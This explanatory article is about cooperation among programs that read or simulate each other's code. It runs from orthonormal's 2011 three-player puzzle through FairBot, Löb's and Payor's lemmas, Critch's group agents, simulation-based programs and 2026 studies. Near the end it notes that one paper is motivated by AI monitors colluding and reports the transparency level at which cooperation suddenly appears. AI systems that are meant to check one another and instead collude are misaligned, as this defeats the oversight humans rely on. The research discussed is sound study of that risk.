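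If TDT agents, CliqueBots and CooperateBots each make up a third of the population, the TDT agents average 4.67 children, the CliqueBots 4.44 and the CooperateBots 2.67. The CooperateBots gradually disappear. By then the TDT agents outnumber the CliqueBots, and the larger of these two groups wins.

Short-sighted TDT agents get no such help. Their lead over CliqueBots is the same whether the rest of the population is DefectBots or CooperateBots, so they may do well for a while but lose once the other programs are gone.

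One commenter proposed an improved CliqueBot that also cooperates with anything it doesn't classify as a serious rival. This would remove CliqueBot's disadvantage, but the program would then have to identify its rivals, and much of CliqueBot's appeal is that it doesn't have to evaluate anything.

### Which agents count as the same?

All these calculations assume that TDT agents cooperate with one another. Vladimir Nesov doubted that this follows from TDT in general, because Yudkowsky had not specified the theory fully enough. Nesov accepted the assumption for orthonormal's game because the game is symmetric. Agents that differ in relevant ways might bargain instead.

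Suppose two TDT programs play in a trio with a DefectBot, and one of them commits to cooperating only 70% of the time. The other then averages 2.1 children if it always cooperates, slightly more than the 2 it would get if both defected. The program that made the commitment averages 3.6. Both do better than if they had both defected, so reasoning about the benefits of cooperation doesn't by itself lead them to an equal split, where each would get 3.

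Another problem is deciding which agents are similar enough. Read strictly, the phrase "all other instantiations and simulations" in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* could exclude an agent that differs in some trivial way, as Omega's near-copies may. In the comments on *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, orthonormal suggested treating two situations as the same unless their differences greatly affect what is at stake for the agent. A commenter replied that this was somewhat circular, because one thing the theory had to explain was how similar situations must be for similar decisions to have equally good results.

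Another reader of the puzzle thought that agents with access to each other's code don't need to be the same. Each would only need to read the other's program and see that it will cooperate if they do. A working program would have to specify how an agent can establish this about an opponent that is reading its code at the same time.

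## Cooperation among three or more programs that read each other's code

Game theorists had been studying programs that read each other's code since the 1980s. In a *program game*, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the source code of all the others, and its output is the player's move. A set of programs is a *program equilibrium* if no player can raise its payoff by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. The term comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), which starts from the observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read and compare.

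Preston McAfee described this setting in 1984, as did J. V. Howard in 1988. As Oesterheld told Filan in the AXRP interview, the early papers all found the same program for the prisoner's dilemma, the two-player CliqueBot. In 2011, Orthonormal's post *Decision Theory Paradox* used the name CliqueBot for the three-player version. Barasz and colleagues used it for the two-player program in 2014, without citing Orthonormal's post.

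### What the folk theorem allows

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, the usual name for a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, state it for any number of players. A set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions. Some choice of moves must produce those payoffs, and the moves may be random as long as the players randomise independently. Each player must also get at least its *minimax* payoff, which is the most it can secure when all the others try to hold it down. (The theorem restricts the available programs, to exclude ones that never finish running.)

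In Omega's game, the worst the other two players can do to an agent is both defect. Its best reply is to defect as well, so its minimax payoff is 2 children.

| Number who cooperate | Payoffs | Possible in a program equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6, 6, 6 | yes |
| 2 | 3, 3, 8 | yes |
| 1 | 0, 5, 5 | no, because the cooperator could secure 2 |
| 0 | 2, 2, 2 | yes |

If each player cooperates with probability p, each expects 2 + 4p children, so the players can all get the same expected payoff, at any value from 2 to 6.

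The free-rider outcome is easy to construct. One player submits DefectBot. The other two each submit a program that cooperates if the other two programs are DefectBot and its agreed partner, and defects otherwise. A partner that switches to defecting loses the other's gift and drops from 3 children to 2. The free rider already has 8, the highest payoff in the game. Nobody gains by changing programs, although all three players would prefer to be the free rider.

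So the theorem doesn't show which equilibrium to aim for. One could also require that an equilibrium survive when several players change programs together. Barasz and colleagues mention work by Monderer and Tennenholtz on such equilibria. This test rules out universal defection in Omega's game, because any two players could switch to CooperateBot and get at least 3 children each. But it doesn't rule out the free rider, because while the third player always defects, the other two can get at most 6 children between them, so no joint change gives both more than 3. The short-sighted TDT agents' reasoning also rules out universal defection but not the free rider.

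### Why matching code is fragile

The programs in Tennenholtz's proof recognise their partners by comparing text, so they are as fragile as the two-player CliqueBot. Oesterheld notes that even an extra space breaks their cooperation.

A third player makes cooperation among CliqueBots more fragile. If one of three CliqueBots contains a stray space, all three defect, and the trio leaves 6 children instead of 18. In a population with ten equally common versions of CliqueBot that don't recognise one another, a random pair will match one time in ten, and a random trio one time in a hundred.

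A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to compile it in advance and check that every program on it would cooperate with the new version too. Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could determine, without such a list, which other programs to cooperate with.

### FairBot and modal agents

Their simplest answer is FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is also strong enough to describe what programs do. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

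Vladimir Slepnev first showed that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is less obvious because each one's cooperation depends on finding a proof about the other. Let □P mean "there is a proof of P". Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove □P → P, then it can prove P. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. Their code gives □A → B and □B → A. A proof that both cooperate would yield a proof of each statement, so □(A and B) → (A and B). By Löb's theorem, "A and B" has a proof, so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

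The two programs don't need to have the same text. They can be written in different programming languages, and in many cases they can even use different axioms. A version that checks only proofs up to some length also works if the limit is high enough.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, even though it could exploit it by defecting. PrudentBot therefore also requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It has to search for that proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Without that assumption, PrudentBot couldn't prove that FairBot will fail to find a proof that DefectBot cooperates.

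Both programs are *modal agents*. A modal agent's choice depends only on what it can prove about how its opponent behaves towards it and towards a fixed set of simpler modal agents. An algorithm can work out how any two modal agents will play against each other. Modal agents treat two opponents alike if those opponents provably behave alike, so CliqueBot isn't a modal agent.

Barasz and colleagues left games with more than two players as an open problem. The obvious extension of FairBot cooperates if it can prove that both of the others cooperate, and by Löb's theorem, three such programs cooperate with each other. In the paper's harder example, three agents must divide a fixed prize, which they lose unless a majority agrees on a split. Suppose the prize is 90 and two of them agree on 45 each. The third can offer one of them 50 and keep 40. The agent now left out can then make a better offer,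 and this can continue indefinitely because every split leaves some pair that could do better together. Proving what the others will do doesn't determine which pair should form.

### Three agents that check the group

In 2023 Andrew Critch published a theorem about cooperation in groups, stated for three agents. Its proof uses a simpler result by James Payor instead of Löb's theorem. Let E be the statement that all three agents cooperate. Each agent has its own proof system, which contains at least Peano arithmetic, and □E here means that all three systems prove E.

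A group is *trustworthy* if □E → E, meaning that if the group proves it will cooperate, it does. Each of Critch's agents cooperates if its own system proves that the group is trustworthy. Everyone therefore cooperates.

| Step | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | E → (□E → E) | If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy. This is true by logic alone. |
| 2 | □E → □(□E → E) | If the group can prove that it cooperates, it can prove that it is trustworthy. This follows from step 1. |
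| 3 | □(□E → E) → E | If the group can prove that it is trustworthy, it cooperates. This is how the agents work. |
| 4 | □E → E | The group is trustworthy. This follows from steps 2 and 3. |
| 5 | □(□E → E) | The group can prove that it is trustworthy, because step 4 is itself a proof of this. |
| 6 | E | The group cooperates. This follows from steps 3 and 5. |

Payor's lemma is the move from step 3 to step 6, and it holds for any statement in place of E. It takes about six lines of logic, while an argument that first proves Löb's theorem takes about eighteen.

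Suppose one of the three players is a DefectBot, the other two agents cooperate only when their check succeeds, and all the proofs are in the same system. The DefectBot's code makes it easy to prove that E is false, so "if there is a proof of E, then E" amounts to "there is no proof of E". To prove that it has no proof of this false statement, the system would have to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this strength. The check therefore fails, both agents defect, and all three players leave 2 children.

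The agents need to choose their proof systems carefully. Suppose agent A's system can prove that agent B's is consistent, but not the other way round. A can then prove that B's system will never prove E. This makes □E → E true, but only because □E is false, and A cooperates. B still defects, so A leaves no children, while B and the DefectBot leave 5 each.

With a shared system, Critch's agents avoid the free-rider problem that defeats short-sighted TDT agents. The table shows how many children an agent of each kind leaves.

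| Other two players | Short-sighted TDT | Critch's agent | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| two of its own kind | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| one of its own kind, one CooperateBot | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| two CooperateBots | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| one of its own kind, one DefectBot | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| two DefectBots | 2 | 2 | 2 |

In a population that otherwise contains only DefectBots, Critch's agents take over, as far-sighted TDT agents do. But Critch's agents refuse the free rider because E happens to cover everyone in the trio, not because they foresee its descendants.

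Payor's lemma doesn't require the group to include every player. Two agents, A and B, facing a DefectBot could run the same check on the statement "A and B both cooperate". The check would succeed, each agent would leave 3 children, and the DefectBot would leave 8. So the lemma shows how a group can cooperate once its members have settled who belongs to it, but the important choice in the 2011 puzzle is who to include.

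### Programs that simulate each other

A practical drawback of proofs is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network or other opaque program. Running the program may still be possible, but two programs that simulate each other never finish.

In Oesterheld's solution for two players, each program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the opponent's move. Each simulation starts 1 − ε further simulations on average, so the chain eventually ends.

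With three players, the natural program cooperates with probability ε without simulating anyone, and otherwise simulates both of the others, so each simulation starts an average of 2 − 2ε more. If ε is 0.1, that average is 1.8, and the tenth level has about 357 simulations on average. Cooper and colleagues show that for any ε below 1/2, such programs may never halt. Solving their equation for ε = 0.1 gives only a one-in-nine chance of halting. Raising ε to 1/2 makes the program halt, but it then cooperates half the time without simulating the others.

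In simple dilemmas, a program can avoid this problem by simulating just one of the other players, picked at random, and copying its move. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma with slightly different payoffs from Omega's. By the same calculation, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium with Omega's payoffs whenever ε is at most 1/2.

The workaround does less well in an evolutionary contest. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two of these programs meet a DefectBot. The DefectBot averages about 3.1 children, below the 6 it would get by cooperating, so the threat works. But the two programs average only about 2.2 each. A lone program among DefectBots does worse than the DefectBots, since it sometimes cooperates and gets nothing in return. In a population of these programs and DefectBots, the programs take over only if they start as more than about 23% of it.

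In other games, copying one player isn't enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which player 1 can punish either of the others, but only by taking 3 from one and giving it to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3. Omega's game avoids this problem because defecting hurts both of the other players equally, so an agent can't choose which one to punish.

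Shared randomness solves the more general problem. Suppose all the programs receive the same infinite list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, a program chooses its move immediately. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, on the same list with one or more numbers removed from the front. All the simulations stop at the same place, the first number below ε. The one-shot game then works like a repeated game that ends after each round with probability ε, and each program chooses its move based on the simulated earlier rounds. No program can determine whether it is in the final, real round. The number of simulations still grows quickly, but most are duplicates, so programs that store their results can finish in a reasonable time.

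Cooper and colleagues use this method to prove a folk theorem for any number of players. The theorem covers every combination of payoffs that the players can produce, including by coordinating random moves, as long as each player gets strictly more than their minimax payoff.

Without a shared list of random numbers, each program has to simulate the others using its own, so it may detect a defection that the other punishers miss. In one of the paper's examples, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. They could take 10 each, but simulation-based programs can't sustain this split as an equilibrium without shared randomness, because stopping a cheat may require two pirates to hire a lawyer at the same time.

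The folk theorem still holds without shared randomness if payoffs are *additively separable*, meaning that each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's move. Omega's payoffs have this form, since an agent gets 2 if it defects, plus 3 for each other player that cooperates. Correlation between the others' moves therefore doesn't change the agent's expected total.

The theorem therefore covers (6, 6, 6) and (3, 3, 8). It doesn't cover (2, 2, 2), which only equals the minimax payoffs, but three DefectBots produce that equilibrium anyway. Simulation-based programs, like proof-based ones, can sustain both full cooperation and the free-rider outcome. Programs that defect after seeing any defection can sustain full cooperation when ε is at most 2/3, and two programs that watch only each other can sustain the free-rider outcome when ε is at most 1/3. These bounds come from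 applying the paper's method for checking an equilibrium.

### Open-source games in 2026

Researchers have recently begun to study which of these equilibria learning or selection would reach. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) replaces programs with adjustable numbers. In its simplest model, a player's probability of cooperating rises with its own number and, γ times as strongly, with its opponent's. Each player repeatedly adjusts its number to raise its own payoff. If they start near the point where both cooperate half the time, players move towards cooperation only if γ is above a threshold, which is 2/3 for orthonormal's two-player payoffs.

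Todorov and colleagues define the model for any number of players but work through only two-player examples, leaving larger populations for later. The model can be extended to three players with Omega's payoffs. If each player responds γ times as strongly to each of the others, a player who increases cooperation loses 2 and gains 3γ from each of the other two, so the threshold falls to 1/3. If the third player always defects, only one player responds and the threshold returns to 2/3. Learners with γ above 2/3 would therefore move towards cooperation even alongside a constant defector, as short-sighted TDT agents do. Those with γ between 1/3 and 2/3 would do so only if all three players respond to one another.

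*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, from November 2026, contains the closest recent counterpart to the 2011 contest. It puts eight programs into a simulated population and matches them in random pairs. One is DupocBot, a FairBot with a limit on proof length. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium among these programs, as one would expect from the folk theorem, but every simulated population ended in full cooperation. Sometimes only DupocBot survived, but more often it coexisted with CooperateBot and a program that simulates its opponent. With a different library of ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

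The experiments also vary how much each program can learn about its opponent. Cooperation appears suddenly as transparency increases. At one setting, no population cooperates when programs have 47% of the information needed to identify an opponent, and every population does at 48%. (The motivating concern is AI systems that are supposed to check one another, where cooperation between them would be collusion.)

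Some of the programs in the paper come from a 2013 LessWrong tournament, but the paper doesn't cite the 2011 puzzle. It covers only two-player games, so it supports orthonormal's starting point, that conditional cooperators do well in pairs, but doesn't test what happens in trios.
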